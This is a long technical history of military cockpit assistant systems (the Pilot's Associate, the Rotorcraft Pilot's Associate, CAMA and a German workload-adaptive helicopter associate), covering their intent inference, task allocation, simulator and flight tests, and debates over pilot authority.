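Lockheed's first major demonstration, in March 1988, tested whether the parts could work together. In a cockpit simulation, the system dealt with the stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. The team had expected this and planned to use faster computers by about 1990. The Air Force was pleased with the result and hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within three years. A second demonstration, in November 1989, added reasoning with less perfect sensor data. The Air Force then moved the project into further development to prepare the system for the time pressure and uncertainty of combat.

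Rouse and Hammer examined the interface more closely, though with only one pilot and one scenario. The pilot had retired from the Air Force with 5,000 flying hours and already knew the mission, the displays and the Pilot's Associate. He watched a recorded mission in which four fighters escorted eight F-15E fighter-bombers to an enemy airfield, but he could not control the aircraft. The team used a recording partly because a live run would have taken several times longer than the real mission. The pilot commented on what the displays showed, and the experimenter asked about anything that looked questionable.

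They found 22 problems in 37 minutes. Six came from missing inputs. For example, the software could not represent the pilot's need to know where certain friendly aircraft were. The system switched the display to a side view for every missile evasion, whether the missile came from the ground or high altitude. The pilot did not recognise the name of one proposed plan, and the system announced changes in task allocation that he could already see on his screens. Only one problem came from a wrong numerical setting.

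The interface mostly worked as its designers had planned, and it failed in situations they had not anticipated. More careful tuning would not have fixed most of the faults. Rouse and Hammer had meant to trace each error back through the plan-goal graph, but the search usually stopped early because the graph lacked the relevant knowledge.

The test was weaker evidence about intent inference. Either the planners or the pilot's actions could activate a plan, so a correct display did not prove that the software had inferred the pilot's intent. Rouse and Hammer wrote that the ideal test would run the interface without the planners, which the recording made impossible. They also had no comparison with a pilot flying the same mission without an associate.

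Larger tests followed. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) describes a Lockheed test programme that ran from computer simulations of combat to an evaluation with pilots in the loop. Miller and Dorneich record that each team had demonstrated a full simulated mission by 1991, but they give no figures for survival, workload or how often the software identified the pilot's plan correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* (2013), Lockheed's technical lead, writing as David S., recalled that Air Force pilots praised the final demonstration. Their praise suggests that they found the displays useful, but it cannot show that they would have fought better.

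Banks and Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and program manager, wrote that the program "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design" (quoted by Good Science Project). They said there had been too little research on reasoning under uncertainty, models of the pilot and development tools. They also warned that nobody had good methods for verifying a large knowledge-based system. That problem follows from the 22 faults, since a tester working from the design documents will tend to miss the same situations the designer missed.

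Miller and Dorneich also write that teams in different companies tended to develop their parts separately and leave integration to the end, which rarely worked. The user interface typically took 5% or less of the effort, even though faults in any other part reached the pilot through it.

### What reached later aircraft

The Pilot's Associate never became standard equipment in an Air Force cockpit. Miller and Dorneich wrote in 2006 that associate technologies were "being incorporated into the F-22 Raptor". The claim is somewhat plausible, because Lockheed's team won the Advanced Tactical Fighter competition in 1991 with the aircraft that became the F-22. But their only source is an ISX Corporation web page, and they do not say which technologies they mean. The F-22 could use ideas from the Pilot's Associate about combining sensor data or arranging displays without using a plan-goal graph,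 so the evidence does not show that it infers its pilot's intentions.

The influence on other research programs is much better documented. Miller and Dorneich count more than 15 major programs in at least five countries that applied associate ideas, which together cost at least $240 million. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* presents the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate as an extension of the earlier work. The German system described in *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA)* was also meant to detect the pilot's intent.

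A machine can perform some tasks without this kind of inference, as a recent flight test shows. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a flight in late 2025 of the X-62A, an experimental fighter jet. The pilots received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and onboard artificial intelligence detected the missile and evaded it. A pilot under missile attack almost always wants to survive, so the warning alone can trigger the response. The pilot's intentions still affect which manoeuvre is best, for example if the aircraft is seconds from releasing a weapon or has a wingman close on one side.

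### Estimating intent from data

A plan-goal graph usually gives a yes-or-no answer, because a rule's conditions hold or they do not. Probabilities can express how far an action supports each plan. McCoy and Boys already suggested stating the software's belief in a procedure as a probability. Bayes' rule gives a way to update it:

P(plan | action) ∝ P(action | plan) × P(plan)

After a pilot acts, the probability that they are following a given plan is proportional to its probability before the action, multiplied by how likely the action would be under that plan. The following invented figures are for a pilot who turns sharply off the route near a known missile site and then selects a weapon.

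| Plan | Before the turn | Chance of this turn under the plan | After the turn | After selecting a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the route | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Avoid the missile site | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Attack a target | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The last column assumes that a pilot would select a weapon at this point with a probability of 0.50 when attacking and 0.05 otherwise. After the turn, avoiding the site is the most likely plan, but a system that acted on it would be wrong almost half the time. The weapon selection then makes attacking the site more likely than avoiding it. A designer could require a probability of, say, 0.75 before the software changes a display and a higher one before it takes over a task. Higher thresholds reduce unwanted help but also delay help.

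Experts can estimate such probabilities, or a program can learn them from recorded flights. In *Intent Recognition on Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, Grace combined a statistical model called a hidden Markov model with a library of standard manoeuvres and studied people flying a simulator. The model treats the current manoeuvre as hidden and infers it from the flight data, using the probability of each manoeuvre following another and the probability of particular flight data during each manoeuvre.

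Grace used the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely sequence. At each moment *t*, the algorithm calculates a score for the best sequence that ends in manoeuvre *j*:

score(j, t) = P(data at t | j) × the largest value, over all i, of [score(i, t−1) × P(j | i)]

At each step, the algorithm tries each possible predecessor *i* for every manoeuvre *j* and keeps only the best. With 20 manoeuvres, this takes 400 comparisons per step, even though the number of possible sequences grows 20-fold. At the end, the algorithm traces the best choices backwards, so later data can change how it interprets an earlier turn. This helps resolve ambiguity but doesn't help when the system needs a quick answer.

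A method like this addresses the weakness the Pilot's Associate had with manoeuvres, because it can tolerate noisy data and pilots who fly the same turn differently. It helps less with plans that are missing from the library. Grace's library was predetermined, and the Viterbi algorithm always returns the best sequence of the manoeuvres it has, even when the pilot is doing something else. A designer therefore has to add a test for data that fit none of the known manoeuvres.

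Recognising a manoeuvre is also not enough to recognise an intention, since the same left turn can be part of an escape or an attack. To learn the difference, a program needs recordings that include what the pilot meant to do. Pilots have to be asked for this information, and their answers after the flight may leave out reasons they had no time to put into words. They can supply many such examples from landings and routine patrols but far fewer from combat, where opponents also have good reason to change their tactics from one fight to the next.

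Researchers in the Pilot's Associate tradition saw the appeal of systems that learn early on. The Learning System for Pilot Aiding, a project from around 1992, aimed to learn new plans, and the information those plans required, from examples of pilots' behaviour. Miller and Dorneich describe it as an exception, because few associate programs had the money to try this.

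## The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in simulation and flight

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million program for a future attack and scout helicopter, applied the associate idea to a two-person cockpit. Boeing tested the system in a simulator and then in a modified AH-64D Apache Longbow. A second crew member makes task allocation harder, because the software has to assign tasks between two people as well as between people and machines.

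The program almost certainly began in 1993, although Miller and Dorneich write that McDonnell Douglas, which soon merged with Boeing, won the contract in 1995 and that the work ended in 1999. The contract number, DAAJ02-93-C-0008, contains the fiscal year 1993. Boeing said the first flight, on 2 October 1998, followed a 60-month development program, which also points to 1993. Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* refers to the contract's "sixth and final year", but a contract that ran from 1995 to 1999 would not have had a sixth year.

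### A cockpit manager built around tasks

The helicopter had two layers of automation. The first, the Advanced Mission Equipment Package, consisted of sensors, radios and targeting systems that each did one job without regard to the crew's goals. The second, the Cognitive Decision Aiding System, was the associate. It merged incoming data into a single picture and assessed the battlefield and the aircraft's condition. Six software planners then suggested actions for routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance.

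The Cockpit Information Manager linked all this to the crew. Christopher Miller of Honeywell and Matthew Hannen of Boeing describe it in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*. It worked from a task network, which had much the same role as the plan-goal graph in the Pilot's Associate. The network contained essentially every task a crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of doing each. Before takeoff, specialists prepared a version for the mission. In flight, tasks were marked as expected, active or completed based on the crew's actions and outside events.

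The helicopter's sensors could not detect every event. If soldiers fired rifles at the helicopter, the associate might detect nothing, but the pilot would swerve, swing a weapon round and call the other aircraft. A program called the Crew Intent Estimator compared such patterns of action with stored templates. It could then add "actions on contact", the Army's term for the first response to an unexpected enemy, to the list of active tasks.

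Whenever the list changed, the manager was designed to work out a new cockpit configuration:

1. It chose who would do each task that had not yet started: the pilot, the copilot, the automation or some combination. It could choose only from "legal" combinations, meaning those that the crew had approved in advance.
2. It looked up what information the people involved would need, in order of priority, and assigned that information to particular screens, symbols or sounds.
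3. It estimated the workload that each crew member would have under this arrangement.
4. It scored the whole configuration. Workload counted against it, and so did any information left out, any departure from where pilots expected to find things and any unnecessary change to the displays.
5. If time remained, it revised its choices and scored the new version. When time ran out, it sent the best version to the cockpit.

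Most of these recalculations changed nothing the crew could see. But when an enemy appeared, the manager could replace route markings on the map with threat symbols, zoom in on the area around the threat and bring up a page of flight information. If the crew decided to attack, the copilot might get a weapons page instead.

The workload estimate was based on the list of tasks, not on the people doing them, so it would be the same for a fresh copilot and an exhausted one.

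### Three ways to send a spot report

Miller and Hannen use the spot report, a short message about an enemy sighting, to explain legal combinations. A crew might authorise three of them: the copilot prepares and sends the report, the automation prepares it and the copilot approves it, or the automation prepares and sends it without approval. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, these are roughly level 1, level 5 and level 7 or above. The crew could also mark one as strongly preferred, and the manager would weigh that preference against the benefit of a lower workload.

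Miller (2000), in *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself*, says that pilots and engineers weighted the manager's design goals by comparing them two at a time. For example, if they judged low workload twice as important as respecting the crew's preference, and respecting that preference twice as important as a stable display, the weights would be in the ratio 4:2:1.

The following example uses those weights. All of its numbers are invented, and the real scoring function had more terms. Each allocation gets penalty points from 0 to 10 on each goal, and the lowest total wins:

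total = 4 × workload + 2 × departure from preference + 1 × display change

The crew in this example prefers the copilot to write the reports. "Quiet" means a distant sighting on an uneventful leg, and "contact" means that the crew is also evading a threat.

| Who does the report | Workload (quiet / contact) | Departure from preference | Display change | Total, quiet | Total, contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
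| Copilot alone | 2 / 8 | 0 | 3 | **11** | 35 |
| Automation, copilot approves | 1 / 2 | 4 | 1 | 13 | **17** |
| Automation alone | 0 / 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

On the quiet leg, the copilot keeps the task because the automation wouldn't help enough to justify overriding the crew's preference. During contact, the automation drafts the report and the copilot approves it. If a second threat raised the workload of checking the draft from 2 to 3, the total for this shared option would be 21, and the automation would send the report on its own.

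A crew can try to prevent this last outcome in two ways. Marking the option as undesirable raises its penalty, but a high enough workload can still outweigh the penalty. Removing the option from the legal list rules it out completely. The crew therefore exercises its authority over allocation mainly through this list, which it draws up on the ground. The list is a better safeguard than a general permission to help because it lets the crew consider each task separately.

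The manager also allocated only tasks that had not yet started. It might assign the next report to the automation, but it was not designed to reassign one the copilot had already begun writing.

### Eight pilots in Boeing's simulator

Boeing ran full-mission simulations at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Automatic task allocation was not implemented, for lack of time and money, and intent estimation covered only one task, actions on contact. The simulations therefore tested a system that rearranged the crew's displays, and their results cannot show whether the allocation algorithm worked.

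The rest of the set-up was realistic. Eight pilots flew as four crews, and the members of each crew trained together. They averaged 10.8 hours of practice in the simulator and 13.9 hours in the classroom over two weeks. People played the operations centre, the friendly artillery and up to three wingmen, and crews chose their own tactics. Each crew flew 14 partial missions of 20 to 50 minutes and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They flew half of each kind with the associate and half with only the advanced equipment. The order varied between crews so that practice would not favour either condition.

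This was a demanding comparison because both conditions had the same sensors, radios and targeting systems. In a comparison with an ordinary Apache, the benefits of the associate would have been mixed with those of better equipment. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) examined the equipment separately. Four crews flew with both the advanced package and a baseline package with less equipment and shorter sensor ranges.

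In the Boeing study, pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about six aspects of a task. The average fell from 57 points with the equipment alone to 46 with the associate, a statistically significant difference.

| Rating | Equipment alone | With the associate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 57 | 46 | Yes |
| Physical demand | 54.5 | 40.3 | Yes |
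| Time pressure | 62.1 | 45.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 62.6 | 48.5 | Yes |
| Frustration | 52.8 | 45.6 | No, but close |
| Own performance | 35.0 | 42.1 | No |

Mental demand also fell significantly. Pilots did not rate their own performance differently on this questionnaire, but when asked separately about particular kinds of mission, they rated themselves more than half a point more effective on a five-point scale with the associate. Miller and Hannen suggest that pilots may have judged their performance by what the cockpit they were using made possible.

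The pilots also rated four display functions: choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing pop-up windows, and moving and zooming the map. Before the test, Boeing had set the pass mark at an average of 3.5 out of 5, and three of the four functions passed. Pilots generally found the functions "of use" or "of considerable use". On average, they reported having to correct them between "seldom" and "now and then", with the choice of symbols needing the least correction. They could switch off any function before or during a mission, but all eight pilots left every function on throughout the full missions.

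Pilots gave intent estimation more mixed reviews. Their average rating was 4.15, where 4 meant "frequently", for how often the system recognised actions on contact when it should have. It was 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often the system did so when they meant to carry on past the enemy. These ratings are impressions, not counts, so they cannot be converted into detection or false-alarm rates. A false alarm could remove navigation symbols from the map while the crew was still following its route. Deliberate attacks were a particular problem because the software could respond as if the enemy had surprised the crew, even though the crew had already chosen to fight.

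The workload result is encouraging, but it rests on four crews. The published test treats the eight pilots as separate cases, even though the two members of each crew flew the same missions and probably affected each other's ratings. The pilots knew which system they were using, and the companies that employed Miller and Hannen had built the one being tested. Boeing also recorded objective performance, but Miller and Hannen wrote their account before the analysis of it was complete. Their figures show that a cockpit that rearranges itself can feel easier to use, but give no evidence that the crews found more targets or survived more often.

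### Four buttons that showed the software's guess

The cockpit had a feature that earlier associate systems lacked. In the upper right of each pilot's instrument panel were four small illuminated buttons. They displayed, in words, what the associate currently took to be:

- the phase of the mission
- the pilot's most important task
- the copilot's most important task
- the associate's own most important task

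If the display showed the wrong task, the pilot could press the button and assert a different one. For example, if it showed "attack" when the crew meant only to observe, correcting that entry would let the manager select new pages, symbols and map settings together, so the pilot wouldn't have to undo each change by hand.

Miller and Hannen's pilots rated the four buttons from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, with the button for the associate's own task scoring lowest. But some pilots complained that they had not had enough training with the buttons.

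In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller think the display may explain why pilots accepted a system that sometimes misread their intentions. They compare a silent associate to a car navigation system. A driver decides to stop for milk, and the system says to turn right. Unless it shows the new destination, the driver cannot tell whether the turn leads to the shop or follows the old route. This doubt remains even if the system always infers the user's intentions correctly, because the user cannot see that it has.

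The display also suited the way crews already worked. Miller recalled in a later chapter on human-machine etiquette that pilots had found early versions of the associate offered help far more readily than necessary. The team had also noticed that pilots and copilots spent nearly a third of their time telling each other their intentions and plans, and the buttons included the software in a small part of that communication.

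Nobody tested this explanation directly, as every crew that flew with the associate had the buttons. Miller later wrote that the display seemed to have improved the combined performance of crew and system, but the 1998 ratings cannot separate its effect from that of the rest of the associate. Miller and Hannen write that pilots were also tolerant because they found the system almost always predictable. A third reason may be that the test lacked automatic allocation, so a wrong guess mostly produced the wrong display, which a pilot could notice and correct. Pilots might have been less forgiving if the same guess had sent a report to headquarters.

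### The flights at Yuma

The associate first flew at Mesa in October 1998. The two-hour flight checked the helicopter's handling up to 155 knots and confirmed that the new cockpit worked in the aircraft. Boeing expected to hold the full demonstrations at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in January and February 1999, but they took place that summer.

By the public unveiling in late July, Boeing had logged more than 90 flight hours and planned about 50 more. In October, Boeing reported more than 91 successful sorties in two months of testing at Yuma and more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August. Some of the flying was for publicity, with journalists and officials coming to Yuma to ride in the prototype.

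Boeing's announcements describe an associate that arranged displays, combined data from the aircraft's own sensors and other sources, planned routes, calculated fuel and helped fly the aircraft. In simulated battles it ranked targets, chose firing positions and coordinated the handover of targets between helicopters. It could also start actions on contact, and the pilot could accept or reject anything it suggested. The announcements don't list which functions were switched on for each sortie.

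They also give no results beyond hours and sorties, omitting workload scores, the rate of correct inference and any comparison with the same helicopter flying without the associate. The flights showed that the software could run on a real Apache with live data, which the Pilot's Associate had never done in a fighter. Boeing said the technology needed more tests before the Army could field it.

The associate probably never reallocated tasks between the pilot, the copilot and the automation in flight. In 1998 Miller and Hannen listed the changes under way for the flight version: better window placement, finer control of the map and fewer false responses during deliberate attacks. The list did not include automatic allocation, the largest missing piece. Neither Boeing's announcements nor Miller and Dorneich's history mentions automatic allocation when describing the flights. Any evidence to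 the contrary is most likely to be in *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*, a conference paper on the tests by Robertson, a Boeing engineer. An autopilot that the pilot engages or a route that the pilot accepts would not count, because the pilot makes the change.

### What the Army kept

Lopez reported in Flight International that, as of 2000, the Army's Apache program office planned to install the system in helicopters rebuilt under a third production contract, which was to cover 218 aircraft from 2007. It was unclear whether the Army would add it to the 530 Apaches in the first two contracts. The Army was also considering it for the Comanche scout helicopter and for a command version of the Black Hawk. Boeing intended to use it in the ground station of an unmanned combat aircraft.

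A year later the money was going to a narrower purpose, according to the US Army's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2001). It was paying for work on "cognitive decision aiding" for helicopter crews, mainly to help them operate alongside drones. In fiscal year 2000 an Apache had controlled the route and sensors of a Hunter drone. For 2002, the Army planned to fly an Apache equipped with a "Warfighter's Decision Aid" together with Hunters and other aircraft, as part of the Hunter Standoff Killer Team project. Funding for this research was to grow from $2.0 million in 2000 to $8.1 million in 2002.

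The budget document still lists a better distribution of the crew's workload as an aim, but none of the work it describes involves software moving tasks between the pilot and copilot. Miller and Dorneich trace the associate's technology through the Hunter project and several others to a decision aid for the Army's planned family of ground vehicles. The Army thus kept the parts that combine data, plan and advise. It cancelled the Comanche in 2004, and there is no sign that the complete associate entered service on the Apache. By 2017, Army researchers were pursuing what the US Army's *Science and technology supporting future Army aviation* calls "supervised autonomy", in which pilots oversee basic flying tasks instead of performing them.

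### Authority and the cost of being asked

The Pilot's Associate team had started with ten "commandments" for its software, which Miller summarises as two: the pilot is always in charge, and controlling the associate must take less effort than the associate saves. These can conflict, because a pilot who approves every action is in charge but may save no effort.

Funk and Miller argue that when a system adapts to a changing situation, someone has to manage the adaptation. If the pilot does it, workload rises, and if the machine does it, the machine becomes less predictable. They conclude that a system for complex situations probably cannot both reduce workload and be perfectly predictable. They thought the Pilot's Associate had gone too far towards autonomy. The Army's cockpit was a compromise in which the software made the changes, but the pilot could see the reason and overrule it.

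Miller and Dorneich accept that reducing workload always means giving up some control. Like Billings and Woods, they argue that a pilot who is responsible for the aircraft must keep final authority over it. They add that the laws of war require a human to authorise the use of force. This legal argument also applies to software that does not control weapons, because filtering the information behind a decision to fire may weaken the human's authority even if the human pulls the trigger. A display manager that removes symbols from a map is a modest example of such filtering.

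Their advice on interfaces starts from the assumption that the software will sometimes be wrong. An off switch is useful but crude, because it removes the good help along with the bad. They suggest several finer controls:

- The pilot can approve a display change before it happens.
- The system can announce a change that is coming or one that it has just made.
- The pilot can return quickly to the previous display.
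- When the map moves, a small inset can show the earlier view.

The four buttons gave pilots broader control. Pilots could in effect tell the system that they didn't intend to attack and that it should stop trying to help them do so.

Miller and Dorneich call these lessons personal opinions. Miller had worked on associate systems for 17 years, so the opinions are well informed, but they come from building the systems, not from experiments comparing forms of control. One is a warning about asking pilots what they want, because users' first ideas about how they would like to work with an associate often changed after even a short time with a real one. A crew's list of legal allocations also consists of first ideas, and no crew in the 1998 simulation had the chance to find out whether it would change its list after a few missions.

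## German crew assistants from CAMA to a workload-adaptive helicopter system

German researchers began by asking when a machine should step in. Reiner Onken, an engineer at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, set out two requirements for cockpit assistants in 1993, and his group and its successors have built systems around them ever since. The early systems warned and advised crews, while a recent one for helicopters can also take over a task when a pilot is too busy to do it.

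### Attention before workload

Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, restate the two requirements:

- **Attention.** The assistant must present the full flight situation and guide the crew towards the task that is objectively most urgent.
- **Overload.** If the crew understands the situation and still has too much to do, the assistant must automatically turn it into one that the crew can handle normally.

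The order matters because a crew that has overlooked a fuel leak may only need a reminder, while a crew that knows about the leak but is also evading a missile needs less to do. An assistant that took over the fuel system in both cases would needlessly push the first crew out of the loop.

Both requirements are demanding, because a machine can't point to the most urgent task unless it can assess the situation itself.

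Onken's group first tried the idea on airline flying, with the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY). Its 1994 flights were the first of their kind in the world, according to *25 Jahre Forschungsflugzeug ATTAS* (2010), the German aerospace centre DLR's retrospective on its research aircraft. Gerlach and Onken describe the flights in Taylor and Reising's workshop volume *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995). In eleven hours of flying, the test aircraft carried CASSY from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hanover, broke off an approach at each airport and returned.

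CASSY could get air traffic control's instructions from the pilot's spoken readback. It then incorporated them into the flight plan, which was faster than entering them in the flight management systems of the time. It also detected pilots' errors, some of which were deliberate. Gerlach and Onken report that wrong warnings were infrequent and never critical, but they give no counts.

### Error or intention

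The German defence ministry then funded the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), a prototype for two-pilot transport aircraft. A typical mission began with instrument flight through busy airspace. The crew then entered hostile territory through a corridor, flew low behind hills to a drop zone and left by another corridor. Threats and orders could change on the way, so a crew that departed from the plan might be making a mistake or responding sensibly to a change.

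CAMA separated the two by comparing the pilot's actions with two models. One was rule-based and came from handbooks and air traffic regulations. The other described the habits of the individual pilot. Gerlach and Onken's account of CASSY, which used the same approach, shows how such a comparison can work:

1. The flight plan and the aircraft's progress along it determine what the pilot should be doing now.
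2. The rule-based model gives the expected altitude, speed, heading and aircraft settings, with a tolerance for each.
3. The individual model adjusts these values to the pilot's own preferences.
4. If the pilot's behaviour goes outside the tolerances, the software compares it with stored patterns of intentional behaviour, such as abandoning an approach or flying round a thunderstorm.
5. If a pattern fits, the software treats the deviation as an intention and revises its plan. If none fits, it treats the deviation as an error and warns the pilot.

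CAMA proposed a correction along with the warning. When it recognised that the pilot intended to change the plan, the pilot didn't have to explain the change. Lenz and Onken call this implicit communication.

Like the earlier Pilot's Associate, CAMA treated unexplained actions as possible errors and depended on a library of known intentions. If the software mistakes an intention for an error, the pilot gets an unnecessary warning, but if it mistakes an error for an intention, it rebuilds the plan around the error without warning the pilot. The individual model adds a similar risk, since it could come to classify a pilot's bad habit as normal behaviour.

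CAMA made no autonomous decisions and did not intervene in the weapon system without an order from the crew, according to Brugger and Hertweck, two engineers at Deutsche Aerospace, in Taylor and Reising's volume. If the route led into an area covered by hostile radar, CAMA's planner took a few seconds to calculate a low-level route with the best chance of survival. The crew could accept, change or reject it.

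This only partly met the overload requirement. A finished route saves the crew most of the planning, but someone still has to review and approve it.

### Ten transport pilots and a research aircraft

In November 1997 and May 1998, ten German Air Force transport pilots from a wing at Landsberg flew with CAMA in the university's simulator. Each flew a full transport mission three times. The researchers added bad weather, crossing traffic, changing missile sites and a diversion to a new destination to make the workload realistic.

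Afterwards the pilots rated CAMA on seven-point scales, on which 1 was the best score. They judged whether they had always understood its actions, whether it had made them aware of their own mistakes, and whether it was restrained or pushy. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots also judged CAMA to have improved flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival.

Ratings like these are good evidence of whether a warning was irritating or an explanation made sense, since only the pilot can say, and pilots who find an assistant pushy are likely to switch it off. They are much weaker evidence on survival, because a pilot who gets home safely doesn't know whether he would have been shot down without the assistant. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare missile hits, or time spent within range of missiles, on similar missions with and without CAMA. Lenz and Onken report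 no such comparison, but they refer to a separate, more objective analysis of the trials that used eye tracking and recorded data.

In March 2000, CAMA flew in ATTAS, the aircraft that had carried CASSY. Experienced air force transport pilots flew instrument and low-level segments. Lenz and Onken describe the tests as successful, and the team recorded sensor data and CAMA's internal states to replay the flights in the simulator. The flights showed that the software could work with a real aircraft's data, but provided little evidence about whether it made crews safer.

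### From two requirements to graded intervention

Onken and Axel Schulte later turned the requirements into rules of conduct for an artificial crew member. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, built a helicopter associate on them. The basic rule is to let the crew work without interference for as long as possible. Three further rules govern when the associate steps in:

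1. If the crew's attention is not on the most important task, guide it there.
2. If the crew is still overtaxed, simplify the situation until the crew can handle it.
3. If the crew cannot do the task at all and failure would cost too much, take the task over as a last resort.

The first two are close to Onken's original requirements. The third goes beyond what CAMA could do, because the associate can act without an answer from the crew.

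The associate was meant for a two-seat transport helicopter working with reconnaissance drones. The commander plans the mission and directs the drones, which are automated enough to follow an order such as "scout this route". This leaves the commander less attention for the helicopter itself, so more of that work falls to the pilot who is flying. Workload can therefore rise for both crew members.

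### Finding the current and future tasks

The associate stores its knowledge in a hierarchical task model, which lists everything the crew might have to do. The model breaks large tasks, such as entering the area of operations, into elementary ones, such as completing a checklist. For each task, it records constraints, the mental resources required and any alternative versions with more or less automation.

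The software tracks gaze, button presses, control movements and speech to work out what the crew is doing. It combines these clues using a method for weighing uncertain evidence, and counts a task as under way if the resulting degree of belief is above 0.5. It then compares current and completed tasks with the mission plan. A task counts as neglected if the crew should have done it by now but hasn't.

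The software places upcoming elementary tasks from the same plan on a timeline and simulates their execution to find periods when too many coincide. It can start helping when the crew neglects a task, when a workload peak occurs or is predicted, or when there is a critical event such as a system failure or a new threat.

### Estimating workload from tasks

The workload estimate comes mainly from the tasks and not from the pilot's body. Each task has eight demand values:

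| Stage | Resources |
|---|---|
| Seeing | Visual-spatial, visual-verbal |
| Hearing | Auditory-spatial, auditory-verbal |
| Thinking | Cognitive-spatial, cognitive-verbal |
| Responding | Manual, vocal |

The Apache workload model of 1992 added up the demands on each of its scales separately. The Munich software also accounts for conflicts between resources, following the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. A simplified version of the calculation is:

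workload = sum of all demands + sum of the conflicts between each pair of resources that two simultaneous tasks use

The numbers in this example are invented. Taking off needs 3 units of visual-spatial capacity, 2 of cognitive-spatial and 2 of manual. Finding the helicopter's position on the map needs 2 visual-spatial and 2 cognitive-spatial. Listening to a radio call needs 2 auditory-verbal and 2 cognitive-verbal. The conflict value is 1.0 if both tasks use the same resource and 0.2 otherwise.

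| Tasks at the same time | Demands | Conflicts | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff and map | 11 | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| Takeoff and radio call | 11 | 1.2 | 12.2 |

With a threshold of 13, only the map would cause a workload peak, although both combinations have the same total demand. The separate values also show that this pilot has too much to look at, so a spoken message would be better than another window on the screen.

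This estimate, like the one in the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, doesn't account for how tired the pilot is. But unlike a raised heart rate, it shows which tasks are causing the workload.

### Choosing how much to help

Once something triggers the associate, it traces the problem to a task and chooses a response:

1. It checks whether the crew is already working on the problem.
2. If not, it adds the missing task to the crew's current tasks and recalculates the workload.
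3. If the crew could cope with the extra task, it shows a message and highlights the relevant objects on the display.
4. If the crew could not cope, it simplifies the work. It can offer a button that carries out the proposed solution, or raise the level of automation.
5. If the crew could not cope and the risk is high or extreme, it may do the task itself. A synthetic voice announces this, and the display adds the task to a list.

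The message does not change how work is divided. With the button, the crew can hand the task over voluntarily, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the system takes over the task, the handoff is forced, at about level 7.

In one simulated mission, the pilot mistakenly switched on the landing lights in an area that might have contained enemies. He was flying low and had little capacity for another manual task, so the associate offered to let him turn the lights off with the button on his control stick. He pressed it, and they went off.

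In another case, the commander forgot to send a drone to scout the next leg of the route while he was busy with a different drone. The associate predicted a workload peak and raised the automation level of the mission planner, which then proposed the missing task. Because the task was urgent, the associate also accepted the proposal on the commander's behalf.

In a third, more dangerous case, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off with enemy troops approaching from the south, and the pilot had to exceed the engine's limit for continuous power. He hadn't finished the after-takeoff checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. Gaze tracking showed that he was dividing his attention between the takeoff and the map. The task model had three versions of the checklist task, and the associate selected the fully automatic one. The pilot gave it 6 out of 7 for making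 him feel supported and 5 for the clarity of its strategy.

This last intervention was sensible, but it stretches the last-resort rule, because the pilot knew how to complete a checklist and would probably have done so a little later. In practice, the associate takes over when a pilot is too busy to do an important task in time, and pilots will be too busy far more often than they will be completely unable to do a task. How often the associate intervenes therefore depends heavily on the workload threshold and on how the designers classified risks.

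### Seven pilots and 45 interventions

Seven military helicopter pilots, with an average of about 3,900 flying hours, tested the associate in Munich. They formed four crews, with one pilot serving in two. After about two days of training, they flew six transport, medical evacuation and rescue missions over three days, averaging 46 minutes each. The commander directed three drones. The researchers filled the missions with sudden threats and changes of objective because experienced pilots rarely make mistakes under a normal workload. The pilots found the missions very stressful but realistic.

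All crews flew with the same version of the associate. Brand and Schulte explain that they chose an exploratory design, without hypotheses or a comparison condition, because they had few pilots and the missions were too complex to repeat exactly. They reviewed 45 interventions in detail with the crews.

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
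| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| The associate helped too little | 14% |
| The associate took away too much work | 11% |

Pilots approved of the associate's help more often than they understood it, and in about a fifth of cases they could not clearly tell which kind of intervention they were getting. Occasionally a pilot and the associate started the same task at the same time, and the pilot then had to work out what had happened. Brand and Schulte suggest announcing changes in the division of work beforehand. That would make the associate more predictable, but the announcements would take up some of the attention that the help is meant to save.

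The 45 interventions also came from only seven pilots, an average of about six each, so they are not fully independent evidence, and one enthusiastic pilot could raise several of the percentages.

Brand and Schulte also write that the associate several times prevented the total loss of the helicopter, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. Such cases are better evidence than a rating, because it can be observed in the simulator that the gear was up and that the software lowered it. But they can't establish how many accidents the associate would prevent overall, because a pilot without it might have noticed in time, and pilots who have learned that it catches forgotten checks may become less careful about them.

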